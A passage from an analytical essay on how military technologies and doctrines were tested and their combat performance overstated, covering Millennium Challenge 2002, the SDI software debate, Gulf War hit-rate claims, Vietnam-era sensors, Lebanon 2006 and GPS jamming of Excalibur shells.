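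A restarted experiment can still be useful if analysts count the first result and treat the second run as a separate trial under easier conditions. But senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated all eleven major concepts, and the trade magazine SIGNAL reported that it had "tested and validated" them. By September, Kernan was more careful. He said that he had put forward only two of the four main concepts as more or less certified, and that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet". A defeat and a failed intelligence tool had delayed that concept, but he still called it sound and predicted that it would become doctrine.

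Some of the favourable verdicts were reasonable, because a scripted war can still show whether a headquarters forms quickly, or whether commanders in different places can plan together over a network. The Defense Science Board found the evidence on both points strong. It was not persuaded that the exercise had taught much about carrying out effects-based operations, and complained that the command's presentations mixed results with opinions. It also could not tell from them how far the exercise had included an enemy trying to keep American forces out of the region, though such an enemy had sunk the fleet. In the terms used earlier, the exercise supported several device claims, but testing the system claim, that the whole force would quickly beat a determined enemy, required an enemy who was allowed to win.

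Other victories from the same weeks are equally hard to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes an Air Force general as saying that stealth aircraft managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Some of those defences may have been the ones whose crews had orders to turn on their radars and absorb the strikes.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Millennium Challenge could have been an honest trial, but some systems can't have one before the war they are meant for. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, computers would direct sensors and weapons, many of them in space, against thousands of Soviet warheads. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined the programme's panel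 on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

Parnas began with the difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge carries ten tonnes, it will carry nine, so a few tests cover the whole range of loads. A large program has too many separate states for engineers to test them all, and working correctly in one is little evidence that it will work in another. Engineers come to trust it by running it under realistic conditions, usually for years, and correcting the errors that turn up.

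Only a nuclear war would test the whole missile defence system realistically, and it would be over too soon for anyone to correct the software. The programmers would have to guess how Soviet missiles would fly and how Soviet decoys were designed, because the Soviet Union would keep both secret and could change them. They also could not predict which of their own satellites would survive an attack. Parnas concluded that even if the system would work, nobody could have good reason to believe it beforehand. The United States would therefore not dare to give up its own missiles, and the programme would fail in its purpose.

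The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Group, agreed that a tightly centralised system would probably be unworkable. But it replied that if many small groups of weapons fought with little coordination, engineers could test each group separately, and the defence would survive the failure of a few. Parnas objected that the groups would still have to share data to track missiles and recognise decoys, so testing one would not show how they behaved together. And however loosely the groups are connected, they will all fail at once if they are built on the same wrong assumption about decoys.

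Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories offered the telephone network as proof that huge distributed programs can be reliable. The network does show that large software can work, but Parnas had not denied that. Telephone engineers could find errors using millions of real calls every day, and no enemy was designing calls to defeat the network. Even so, a faulty update disabled much of AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours in January 1990.

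Other defenders said that Parnas was demanding perfection, and that an imperfect shield would still make a Soviet attack riskier. Parnas had asked only for software that people could trust, which is a lower standard. The deterrence argument has some merit, since an attacker can't be sure that an untested defence will fail, but accepting an imperfect shield meant abandoning the claim with which Reagan had launched the programme. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view close to Parnas's, judging that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The United States never built the shield, so whether it would have worked remains unknown.

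The simulation behind Millennium Challenge gives Parnas modest support. It joined 42 models, which the command had prepared through a long series of smaller trials. By Kernan's account, his staff still did not realise that the software had placed the fleet beside the coast until Red was about to attack.

### Conditions for an informative test

The opponent's freedom to act, even in ways the planners think out of character, matters most because the doctrines were supposed to work against enemies trying to avoid defeat. Cash defended the ban on chemical weapons partly by arguing that Red's commander, as the organisers had imagined him, would not have used them. Van Riper replied that the character he had been given clearly would have used them if Blue invaded the mainland. Both sides also need realistic equipment. Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it would have owned even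 if the first 50, due in 2008, had arrived a year early.

Testers also need to write down in advance what would count as failure. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, a definition that left out rejection. Cash said that his staff worked hard to make concepts fail and had discarded some, and he may well have been sincere, but under that definition a lost fleet could count as a step towards refinement. A usable criterion would have been something like "the concept fails if Blue's staff misses the opening attack in two runs out of five".

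Finally, the people who judge the result should not run the programme. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who had both worked on the red-team side, say in the *Six Rules* that the staff who developed the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and the controllers, and then ran the analysis. They also say that independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own. Independent judges also need access to the data. The Defense Science Board was independent, but it judged the results from short presentations by the command.

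These conditions are expensive to meet, and a free opponent may end a three-week exercise in its first week. Anderson and Dilegge would therefore keep war games, experiments and live exercises separate. Kernan himself said he would rather test concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and run the fight again without wasting the troops' time. Repetition also makes the evidence much stronger. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a sound concept wins three free contests in a row 51 per cent of the time, and an unsound one less than 3 per cent. Three wins would therefore raise an observer's confidence that the concept is sound from 50 to about 95 per cent. The calculation holds only if the contests are independent, which in practice means using different opponents, each free to look for a different weakness.

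## How combat results were counted and overstated

In war, unlike in Millennium Challenge, the opponent is free to act as it chooses, but somebody still has to count the results. A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. To calculate it, an armed force has to decide how close a bomb must fall to count as a hit and which missions count as attempts. It also needs a battle damage assessment, which is an estimate made after an attack of what the weapons hit and what effect they had. The people who make these judgments usually belong to the force that fired the weapons.

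### One set of launches, two success rates

In October 2003 the head of the US Army's missile-defence command told reporters that the Patriot, a missile that shoots down other missiles, had a perfect record of "nine for nine" in that year's invasion of Iraq. According to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003), the Army had decided to delay releasing the data.

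Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, used a different Army report to make her own count, which appears in *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003). Iraq had launched 23 missiles. One blew itself up and four were out of the Patriot's range, which leaves 18. Patriots intercepted nine of them, and Samson argued that they should have intercepted the other nine too. The same nine successes therefore give two rates:

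9 / 9 = 100 per cent of the missiles that Patriots engaged

9 / 18 = 50 per cent of the working missiles within range

The first rate is a device claim because it describes the interceptor only once a crew has fired it. The second is closer to a system claim because it also counts the missiles nobody fired at, which matter to people under attack. But the second rate may be too harsh. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that a military spokesperson told Arms Control Today that crews had held their fire against six missiles because of where they were going to land. If those six are among Samson's nine, and crews were right to ignore them, the fair figure is 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent.

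### The stealth aircraft's hits

The F-117, an attack aircraft designed to be hard for radar to detect, was among the most celebrated weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. In April 1992 the Pentagon told Congress that 80 per cent of the F-117's bombs had hit their targets. That month the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gulf War’s Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis* that top Air Force officers had estimated a 90 per cent success rate after the war, but that a classified analysis put the share of successful missions at about 60 per cent.

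The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditors were then called, studied the air campaign from 1992 to 1995. It issued a secret report in 1996 and published most of it as *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The auditors interviewed 108 pilots and matched a database of strikes with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage assessments, which they could do for only 357 of 862 strategic targets. For the F-117, they also had the log kept by the wing that flew it. The wing's analysts watched each night's cockpit video and marked bombs as hits or misses.

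In peacetime training, the wing counted a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aiming point as a gross error and a bomb without video as a miss. During the war, it counted a hit whenever a bomb had probably harmed the enemy, even if it had struck the wrong bunker in an ammunition depot. GAO found that 535 of the 1,677 recorded hits, or 32 per cent, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information. Some recorded hits had missed by hundreds of feet, the worst by about 540. In 96 cases, the wing had no video and relied on the pilot's report. Air Force analysts were stricter with the A-10, an older ground-attack aircraft, and credited its pilots with only one tank for every three they claimed.

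If every doubtful hit was a miss, the F-117's rate falls from 80 to about 55 per cent. That is a worst case, and GAO thought some of the doubtful hits were probably genuine. The log records the distance from the aiming point for 360 of them, and half of these bombs fell within about 16 feet, close enough to wreck many targets. Counting that half as hits would raise the rate to roughly 65 per cent.

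Even the 55 per cent covers only bombs that pilots dropped. The wing had orders for 2,271 strikes, and its pilots released bombs on 1,702 of them, or 75 per cent. Bad weather accounted for most of the rest. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore between:

0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

and

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, or 60 per cent

The upper figure matches the leaked one, so the 80 per cent reported to Congress and the 60 per cent in the newspaper may describe the same bombing with different denominators. A planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the lower figure. Pentagon officials confused the two denominators when they commented on GAO's draft. They accepted that the 80 per cent had been exaggerated, but added that "two out of every five bombs delivered were on target". Two in five is GAO's worst case for planned strikes and is too low for bombs actually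 dropped.

The first night shows how much such choices can change a figure. Lockheed, which built the F-117, said that 30 of the aircraft had struck 37 high-value targets that night and brought down Iraq's air-defence system. According to the log, they hit 21 of the 37. Planners had assigned 60 bombs, of which 31 hit, 16 missed and 13 were not dropped. The hit rate was therefore 66 per cent of the bombs dropped, or 52 per cent of those assigned. Sixteen of the 31 hits were doubtful, so 25 per cent of the assigned bombs were undisputed hits. Intelligence analysts assessed 11 of the 15 air-defence targets and recommended striking eight of those 11 again. On the fifth day, Air Force intelligence still described the system as "down but not out".

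Lockheed also said that the F-117s made up less than 2.5 per cent of the coalition's tactical aircraft but attacked 31 per cent of the first day's targets. It got the smaller figure by including in the total fighters that carried no bombs and more than 500 foreign aircraft that never entered Iraq. The F-117s made up 16 per cent of the American aircraft that could aim and drop laser-guided bombs on their own.

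### "One target, one bomb"

Texas Instruments advertised Paveway III, its most advanced guidance kit for laser-guided bombs, with the slogan "one target, one bomb". In May 1991, the Secretary of the Air Force said that hitting an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, but now took one.

GAO checked the slogan against 20 targets that each had a single aiming point, such as a bunker or a bridge. Each had received at least two Paveway III bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. Crews may have dropped more than they needed, however. At Tallil airfield, at least seven guided bombs hit one bunker, although cockpit video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. The last three were wasted because information about the damage was missing or misunderstood, but the bunker would have taken four bombs even with perfect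 information.

GAO also reported that each destroyed target received an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs. This figure is weaker evidence against the slogan, because one numbered "target" could be a whole airfield with dozens of shelters. The guided tonnage ranged from 0.8 tons for an anti-aircraft missile site to 43.9 tons for an airfield. The tonnage also includes repeat attacks that commanders ordered because they did not know whether the first had worked.

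Cloud hampered the guided weapons more than the slogan suggested. Their infrared, television and laser sensors needed a clear view, and haze, smoke, dust and humidity also interfered with them. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the war's 43 days. After early losses at low altitude, commanders kept most aircraft above 12,000 to 15,000 feet, which put more cloud between the sensors and their targets and made the targets appear smaller. Pilots told GAO that they sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck, or whether a target had already been hit. Radar worked through cloud, but in this war it could direct only unguided bombs.

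The manufacturers had promised better results. Grumman said that its A-6 bombers had found and destroyed targets "in any weather, day or night", and General Dynamics made a similar claim for the F-16. The weather was the region's worst in 14 years, which partly excuses the results but not the manufacturers' claims. Even so, it was milder than the weather normally found in many other places. Low cloud usually covers Baghdad 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent at St Petersburg.

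### The Tomahawk's 98 per cent

The Pentagon told Congress that the Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines, had a "launching system success rate" of 98 per cent. This presumably meant that the missiles launched successfully, since 282 of the 288 the Navy launched, or 98 per cent, went on to cruising flight. A reader could easily think it meant that 98 per cent hit their targets.

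In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 per cent of the Tomahawk missiles hit their targets. They credited the Tomahawk with all the damage at its aiming points, even where other weapons had also attacked. The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later studied 230 of the missiles and found that about as many had failed to arrive as had hit, which would put the hit rate at about half. Censors removed the exact figure from GAO's public report, but the Los Angeles Times had already reported that slightly more than half hit. Even that figure counted a missile as a hit if it landed in the dirt some way off and a fragment did minor damage to the target.

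GAO found that the data did not fully support any of the manufacturers' statements it examined. Some companies said they had little information about how their products had performed and had relied on hearsay. But GAO judged that the manufacturers' claims were not noticeably less accurate than many of the Pentagon's own.

### Which findings survive the rebuttals

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) complained that GAO had called the damage assessments faulty and then based critical conclusions on them. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in the same article that GAO had averaged all the strikes made between one damage assessment and the next, so an attack on intact defences counted the same as a later attack on broken ones. Associated Press' *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons* (June 1997) reported that Frederick Frostic, another Pentagon official,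 argued that the complex weapons had faced the toughest defences and so could not be compared with older ones.

These objections seriously weaken GAO's comparison of expensive and cheap weapons. GAO scored each type of aircraft by how many of its targets ended up destroyed. The F-16, a cheap aircraft that mostly dropped unguided bombs, had 1.5 successes for every failure, about the same as the F-117's 1.4. But several types had often attacked the same target, and each got credit for the result. Planners also preferred the F-117 for small, heavily protected targets. GAO called it "inappropriate" to describe costlier aircraft as generally more capable, but its data could not show whether they were, and GAO itself admitted that the data did not allow a comprehensive comparison.

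The comparison of guided with unguided bombs has the same weakness, because crews often used both on one target. Analysts could separate their effects at only a few bridges, where crews needed substantially more unguided bombs than guided ones, although the guided bombs cost more in total.

GAO also compared the F-117 with the F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, on 49 targets that both aircraft attacked. The F-111F scored a hit on 85 per cent of its strikes and the F-117 on 80 per cent, but these rates count strikes rather than bombs. The F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike and needed only one of them to hit. If its bombs were independent, each would need only a 61 per cent chance of hitting to produce that rate, because 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. The F-117 dropped barely more than one bomb per strike, so it may well have been more accurate per bomb. GAO acknowledged that the difference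 in bomb loads could explain the result.

GAO's findings about exaggeration are much stronger, because they don't depend on comparing aircraft. The doubtful F-117 hits come from the wing's own log, and the evidence about cloud comes largely from the pilots. The magazine itself reported an average of 2.2 guided weapons per destroyed target, which contradicts "one target, one bomb". It was more justified in comparing this with 9,000 bombs per target in the Second World War and, by its count, 176 in Vietnam, since even GAO's average of four would be an enormous improvement. The weapons were very good, and GAO agreed that their performance may have been unprecedented, but the official figures overstated it.

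### The Patriot in 1991

On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made the Patriot missile and announced that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. Iraq was firing these ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In March the Army put the success rate at 96 per cent, then lowered it to 69 per cent in May and to 59 per cent in April 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* gives the April 1992 figures as roughly 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel.

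Patriot interceptions were hard to count partly because Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell. Scuds that no Patriot had engaged sometimes came down as debris with a dud warhead, which could be mistaken for a successful interception. The Army's small scoring team included officials from the Patriot programme office, who had an obvious interest in the result. Davis (1992) said in *Operation Desert Storm*, his April testimony to Congress for GAO, that the evidence did not support the project manager's assessment. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, a Congressional Research Service specialist told the same House committee that the Army could justify claiming only "one warhead kill" from the data it had gathered in 1991.

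GAO's second report, *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), found strong evidence of success, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, for about 9 per cent of engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, for another 16 per cent. The other engagements were not all failures, although critics sometimes treat the 9 per cent as the Patriot's success rate. The Army had not collected the data needed to determine the outcomes of those engagements.

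Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the Patriot had not destroyed any Scud warheads. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) notes that he relied heavily on 140 videos by television crews. A Scud falling at about two kilometres a second travels roughly 65 metres between frames of ordinary video, so the footage can show that a warhead reached the ground and exploded but may miss the moment of interception. The true success rate remains unknown, but it was almost certainly far below the 96 per cent that the Army first announced.

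### Counting tanks from the air

Even destroyed tanks, which leave wrecks, are hard to count. The CIA used aerial photographs to estimate that, before the ground attack began in the 1991 war, aircraft had destroyed 43 per cent of the 2,665 tanks in twelve Iraqi divisions. It counted any tank that had not moved as destroyed, including those that had broken down or lost their crews, so the figure may be too high. Army investigators later examined 163 tanks that Iraq had left behind. The Iraqis had abandoned or blown up 78 of them. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which only 28 came from the air. But the team examined only the tanks it could find, and most of the hits may date from the ground battle.

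NATO's 1999 air campaign to drive Serbian forces out of Kosovo produced a much larger gap. When the bombing ended in June, the Pentagon estimated that it had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. In September, after a review, NATO lowered the totals to 93, 153 and 389. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that Air Force investigators who had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter had found only 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces.

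The September and May figures measure slightly different things. NATO counted vehicles that its aircraft had struck, using pilots' reports, video and other intelligence, whereas the investigators looked for wrecks. Serbian troops could have towed some of these away before the investigators arrived, so 14 tanks is a minimum. The Serbians also used decoys, which pilots flying high could have counted as real tanks. The true number probably lies between 14 and 93, too wide a range to say how well the bombing worked against armour.

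### Corrections and purchases

These corrections took between about one year and more than six years. The Army reduced its Patriot claims at a hearing 14 months after Bush's speech. By then, the missile's reputation had helped to justify more money for missile defence. Newsweek's account of the Kosovo search came 11 months after the bombing ended. The F-117's revised rate leaked in 1992, but the public had no detailed official account of it until June 1997, more than six years after the war.

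By then the Pentagon had made many of its purchasing plans. Its 1993 review of American forces cited the performance of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in the Gulf as a reason for its purchasing recommendations. By June 1995, according to GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1995), the services had bought or were developing more than 33 types of guided munition at a cost of about $58.6 billion.

The inflated figures may not have caused these purchases, and the purchases may not have been mistakes. Officials with security clearance could have seen the lower estimates in 1992, and a bomb that needs two or four attempts may still be worth buying if the alternative needs hundreds. The services also planned new GPS-guided bombs, partly because these would work in bad weather. But during those years Congress and the public judged the programmes by figures that the Pentagon later admitted were exaggerated.

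In its 1996 summary, GAO recommended better sensors, better battle damage assessment and a review of the mix of guided and unguided weapons. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) now lists all three recommendations as implemented. According to the same entry, the new sensors still awaited testing and the Pentagon still had trouble producing accurate, timely damage assessments.

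## Why more sensors did not remove uncertainty, and how opponents adapted

Sensors detect physical signs, such as a vibration in the ground or a moving piece of metal, and commanders have to infer from them what the enemy has, where it is going and what it will do next. Staffs with plenty of data still drew wrong conclusions, and opponents who learned what the sensors detected found ways to hide it or fake it. Believers in information dominance had expected that, with enough sensors and fast enough computers, commanders would know the enemy's forces, movements and plans.

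### The sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The electronic battlefield of the Vietnam War, code-named Igloo White, covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), it grew out of a 1966 study by the Jasons, a group of university scientists. They told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that bombing North Vietnam was not working and proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea, but McNamara went ahead.

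Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes or stuck in the ground with only an antenna showing. Seismic sensors picked up the tremor of trucks and marching men. An aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each alarm to a map. From the order and timing of the alarms, analysts worked out a convoy's direction and speed, predicted where it would be, and could have aircraft there within five minutes. The analysts could not locate individual trucks, so the aircraft scattered their bombs over an area.

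The sensors largely worked as claimed. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms, but the sensors detected tens of thousands of trucks. They also did well in 1968 at the siege of Khe Sanh, where even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier project, called them very effective.

Measuring what the bombing had achieved was much harder. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that the Seventh Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in four dry seasons. For 1970–71 alone it first claimed 20,926, then cut that by about 1,500. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. The claim therefore amounted to hitting that whole fleet about six times in one season, while North Vietnam had been acquiring fewer than 6,000 trucks a year.

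Such a count is technically possible, since crews could repair a damaged truck and lose it again. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by an arbitrary 75 per cent, which would leave about 5,200 trucks for that season. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that North Vietnam had imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed, and he thought the claims were a reasonable starting point. Nalty is more doubtful, because North Vietnam may have ordered many of those trucks for its coming offensive, not to replace losses.

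The Air Force tried to verify the reported hits. Crews of the AC-130 gunship, an armed transport aircraft credited with 12,741 of the trucks in 1970–71, taped the view from their night cameras. But fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and interpreters could confirm at most half of the hits. They could not tell how many of those trucks were permanently disabled.

Estimates of the supplies that got through varied even more. The Seventh Air Force reported that 11.7 per cent of the cargo entering Laos in 1970–71 got through, the rest having been lost or used up on the way. General William Momyer, who had commanded that air force earlier in the war, later estimated that about a quarter arrived. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office analysing the war, thought that more than two thirds had reached the battlefield over the whole campaign. These figures cover different periods and count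 losses differently, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. The United States had spent about $2 billion setting up the system, and some $200 million a year running it, without finding out how well it worked.

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail undetected. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had reported unusual traffic beforehand. But no one could tell from a count of trucks that North Vietnam had decided on a full-scale invasion instead of its usual infiltration. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, traced the mistake to an assumption that the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Even heavy traffic on other roads would have gone unrecorded.

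Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, call the project "at best, mildly successful". Colonel Herman Gilster, a former Seventh Air Force analyst, took a kinder view, suggesting that North Vietnam may have attacked in 1972 because the bombing was running down its stocks. He may be right, but the American commanders could not have learned this from their sensors either.

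### Iraq in 2003

By 2003 American networks were much better, especially at showing a force where its own units were, but they were less good at showing front-line troops where the enemy was. In *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (MIT's Technology Review, 2004), David Talbot describes how Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad on 2 April. Marcone said he had almost no information about what was defending it. That night one intercepted message warned him of a single Iraqi brigade, but three arrived, with at least 25 tanks and 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers, against about 1,000 Americans.

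Marcone's battalion won, thanks to better tanks, training and air support. He acknowledged that someone above him may have known what was coming, and higher headquarters often had a far better picture. But the relays that carried large files, such as satellite images, worked only when stationary, and the army was advancing too fast for them. Talbot reports three cases in which Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence about the enemy.

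Better radios could fix that problem, but *Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster 2003), completed days after the battle at the bridge, described a deeper one. H. R. McMaster, then an Army lieutenant colonel and later President Trump's national security adviser, criticised the idea of "dominant battlespace knowledge", which Pentagon writers had defined as including the ability to predict the enemy's next actions with great confidence. He argued that uncertainty in war comes mainly from politics, human behaviour and the enemy's reactions, which sensors do not measure. Before the invasion, planners needed to know whether Iraqi officers would obey an order to use chemical weapons, how hard the army would fight and whether the people of Baghdad would welcome the Americans, and the Iraqis themselves probably did not yet know some of the answers.

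McMaster's best evidence came from Afghanistan, where the enemy was present and physically detectable. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American forces spent two weeks searching a ten-by-ten-kilometre area with satellites, drones and radio intercepts. Drones flew over each helicopter landing zone four times. The search still missed more than half of al-Qaeda's positions, and infantry landed almost on top of some of them. The troops had brought no artillery because their commanders expected surveillance and bombing to be enough.

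That last decision shows why the assumption was dangerous, and not merely wrong. The Army was then designing a new kind of combat unit, with lighter armour, that would "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively". As McMaster reports it, the design rested on a formula:

combat power = ((manoeuvre + firepower + protection) × leadership)^information

Nobody had measured the terms in this formula. It also implies that a unit with no information would have the same combat power however much armour it carried, because any positive number raised to the power of zero equals one. But in a real ambush, armour matters most to the troops who were not expecting an attack.

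Part of McMaster's criticism was aimed at a belief in literal certainty, which few officers held. *Joint Vision 2020*, the successor to *Joint Vision 2010*, warned that information superiority does not mean perfect information. McMaster replied that the warning had no effect on the rest of the document and that a draft revision of July 2002 had dropped it. He praised what networks had done for speed and coordination in Iraq, but he wanted forces that could also fight when the information was wrong.

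The occupation of Iraq supported McMaster's view. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes post-invasion Iraq as "troublingly opaque" to American forces, and says that too much information was often as much of a problem as too little. But in a later essay quoted by Defense Industry Daily, McMaster complained that after six years of war the Army had hardly questioned the assumption. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a programme to equip lighter, networked brigades that was later cancelled.

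### Learning what the sensors detect

Enemies usually came to understand the sensors, though none of these failures required it. The North Vietnamese noticed that an aircraft planting sensors dived at a shallower angle than one dropping bombs, so they knew where to search. They destroyed some of the sensors they found. They tried to fool others by driving animals along the trail and, because one type of sensor detected smells, by hanging buckets of urine in the trees. They may also have played recordings of truck engines. The Air Force scheduled its day patrols to return in the late afternoon, but its gunships could not fly safely until dark, and truck convoys moved during the gap.

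Serbian forces did much the same in Kosovo in 1999. McMaster reports that they let reconnaissance aircraft photograph real equipment and then put decoys in its place, and that about 500 of the 3,000 precision weapons NATO used hit decoys. An American radar aircraft detected vehicles by their movement, so the Serbs learned its timetable and parked beside the road while it was overhead. These tricks were cheap and helped inflate the damage counts described earlier. They worked because each sensor responds to one sign of a target, such as heat, noise or motion, which the enemy can often suppress or copy without losing the target itself.

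### Lebanon, 2006

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, went further and built its whole way of fighting around its enemy's strengths. On 12 July 2006 its fighters captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war for 34 days. Three months earlier Dan Halutz, the air force general serving as Israel's chief of staff, had signed a new doctrine that drew on American effects-based operations. *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008), written by Matt Matthews for the US Army, examined that doctrine. According to Mattis's *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Matthews found that the doctrine's Israeli supporters had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, so the army would need few or no ground troops.

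The doctrine described creating a "consciousness of victory" on the Israeli side and a "cognitive perception of defeat" on the other. A brigade commander cannot work out from such phrases which village to take or when to stop. Matthews reported that thousands of the officers who had to carry out the doctrine could not understand its terms, and that senior leaders' orders were so unclear that subordinates interpreted them differently.

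On the first night of bombing, the Israeli air force destroyed much of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket force, whose launchers it had located beforehand. This was a success for precision strike and for Israeli intelligence. But most of Hezbollah's rockets were short-range and small enough to hide in houses, orchards and bunkers, and a crew could fire and take cover before an aircraft arrived. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets into northern Israel and was still firing heavily on the last day of the war. When Israeli ground troops advanced, its fighters met them from prepared positions with modern anti-tank missiles. Hezbollah also had little of what the doctrine proposed to paralyse, because its village units had their own stocks and could fight on without orders from Beirut.

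In its final report in January 2008, a government-appointed Israeli commission led by the retired judge Eliyahu Winograd found that Israel had started a long war that ended without a clear military victory, and that a few thousand men had held out for weeks against the strongest army in the Middle East. The commission put much of the blame on how leaders made decisions. They went to war without choosing between a short, hard blow from the air and a large ground operation to clear the rockets, and then put off the choice for weeks.

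That failure had causes besides doctrine. Israeli soldiers had spent years policing the Palestinian territories, and many units, especially reservists, had hardly trained for a conventional battle. Matthews treated this as a cause alongside the doctrine. The prime minister and the defence minister had little military experience, and memories of Israel's eighteen-year occupation of southern Lebanon made any large invasion unattractive. Mattis, whose 2008 guidance cited the war as evidence against effects-based operations, accepted that there were several reasons for the poor performance. The doctrine manual was only three months old, so it can't have caused the tank crews' lack of training. More plausibly, the doctrine gave leaders who already wanted to avoid a ground war a professional reason to think they could.

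Israel's defenders also point to the aftermath. That August, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war, and the border stayed mostly quiet until October 2023. So the bombing may have achieved deterrence, though it did not stop the rockets or paralyse Hezbollah.

### Excalibur in Ukraine

Hezbollah had years to prepare, but Russian forces in Ukraine adapted to the American Excalibur artillery shell within months of its arrival. Excalibur steers itself to a set of coordinates by GPS. The satellite signal is very faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a transmitter near the target can drown it out. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that about 70 per cent of Excalibur shells had hit their targets when Ukraine first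 used them, and that six weeks later only 6 per cent did. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that the hit rate had fallen below 10 per cent over several months and that Ukraine had stopped using the shells in 2023.

The accounts differ on how quickly the decline happened, but agree on roughly where it ended. If the shells are independent, the average number needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate:

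1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 shells

1 / 0.06 ≈ 17 shells

The shell had not changed, and the original figure of 70 per cent may have been accurate, but it measured performance against an army that had not yet organised its jammers to stop the shell. A planner who used that figure to decide how many shells to buy for the following year would have bought about a twelfth of the number needed.

### The fallacy of the last move

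In 1969 the physicist Herbert York, a former head of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called this kind of mistake the "fallacy of the last move". It is the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the opponent will not find a way to counter it.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes the standard example, which soon came from York's own field. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several nuclear warheads to widely separated targets. They were expected to offset the growing Soviet missile force and overwhelm any Soviet defence. American officials assumed the Soviet Union would need a generation to make warheads small enough to copy the idea. In 1971 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, called the technology the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons.

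Soviet engineers matched it within a few years. They also had larger missiles, each of which could carry more warheads than an American one, so the innovation ended up favouring the side it was supposed to hold back. And it made both sides less safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying the other side's force takes 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it takes:

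(1,000 × 2) / 10 = 200 missiles

The attacker would still have 800 left. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire first. The United States would have been safer if neither country had built such missiles, but its officials had compared a world where only America had them with one where nobody did.

### When the answer fails

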